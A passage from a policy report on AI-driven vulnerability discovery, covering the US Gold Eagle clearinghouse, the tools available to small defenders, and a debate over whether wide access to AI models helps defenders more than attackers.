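To try to relieve the bottleneck, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. It is supposed to collect reports, remove duplicates, prioritise flaws and help deliver fixes to those who need them. The White House (2026) said in the announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. The government does not seem to have published any since, so there is no fix rate to compare with Anthropic's.

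A month after the clearinghouse launched, its value was still unclear, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Reports come in through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing platform, and human analysts there handle the ones that need coordination. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist, said that the centre could not afford enough analysts. Reports could wait for weeks or months, which would move the queue from the maintainers to the government without shortening it.

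Participation is voluntary, and companies may hesitate to tell the government about flaws they have not fixed. A former government security chief said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about the legal protection companies would get. A central store of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target for hackers.

Dan Lorenc, whose team later found the Black October PHP flaw, told Cybersecurity Dive that sorting real flaws from false ones had become less of a problem. Lorenc thought Gold Eagle would be better used to tell people about flaws and how to respond. This seems right, especially for a town's water supplier that cannot patch a control system and needs to know how else to protect it. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

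Security teams use CVE, the global vulnerability database, to decide what to patch first. AI tools are flooding it and reducing the quality of its data, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*.

### Small organisations and volunteers

Nobody seems to have published a good survey of how many small organisations or volunteer maintainers use AI to find and fix flaws. This gap is serious because the 2024 assumption about investment was most doubtful for these groups.

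Defenders have plenty of free tools. Aspen Digital lists Cisco's Antares, a family of small open-weight models for finding flaws in code, and Capital One's VulnHunter, which looks for them automatically. Small teams can also do a lot with a strong model. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source group in Glasswing from the start, scanned a large body of code with a small team of security experts, according to FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026). But Aspen Digital points out that many defenders have no experience of vulnerability research and so cannot judge a model's output.

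### Does wide access favour defenders?

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release. Saxe adds that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they want, so AI gives them little that is new, while defenders are losing and have every reason to adopt it quickly. As evidence, Saxe notes that AI has been able to help with deception for several years without transforming what attackers do.

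The argument about skilled attackers is good, but it leaves out less skilled attackers, who have more to gain. The argument from motivation is weaker. Saxe's list of what defenders should fix includes exposed administrator pages, missing two-step logins and software with known flaws. Many defenders failed to fix these problems even though they had strong reasons and the tools to do so long before 2026.

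Having more defenders also helps less than one might expect, because each mostly protects its own systems. If 99 out of 100 hospitals repair a flaw, an attacker can still attack the last one. The print-server campaign of August 2026 worked this way.

Aspen Digital accepts that defenders have the advantages Saxe describes but doubts that these will protect them on their own. It describes computing power as "dormant without operators who know what to run on it", and says a programme that hands out models without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal". It still favours easier access for defenders over restriction, but wants training, worked examples and help with validation to come with it. The figures from open-source projects support providing this extra help, since better access to models alone would not have advanced most of those 4,458 reports.

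Saxe's case for wide access is mainly about closed models. Saxe wants providers to offer their strongest cyber tools widely while watching for abuse, and thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on services that monitor them. However, the criminals that Check Point Research observed in early 2026 preferred such services. If attackers did avoid them, defenders would have the better tool, as the 2024 assessment assumed.

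Saxe gives a different reason for supporting open weights. If American companies stop publishing strong models, much of the democratic world may end up running Chinese ones on its servers, and Saxe considers that a greater danger than the help attackers would get from American models. Saxe concedes that stronger American open models could give attackers "more capability in the shadows". Someone could therefore accept Saxe's whole argument and still think that a particular open release helps attackers more than defenders.
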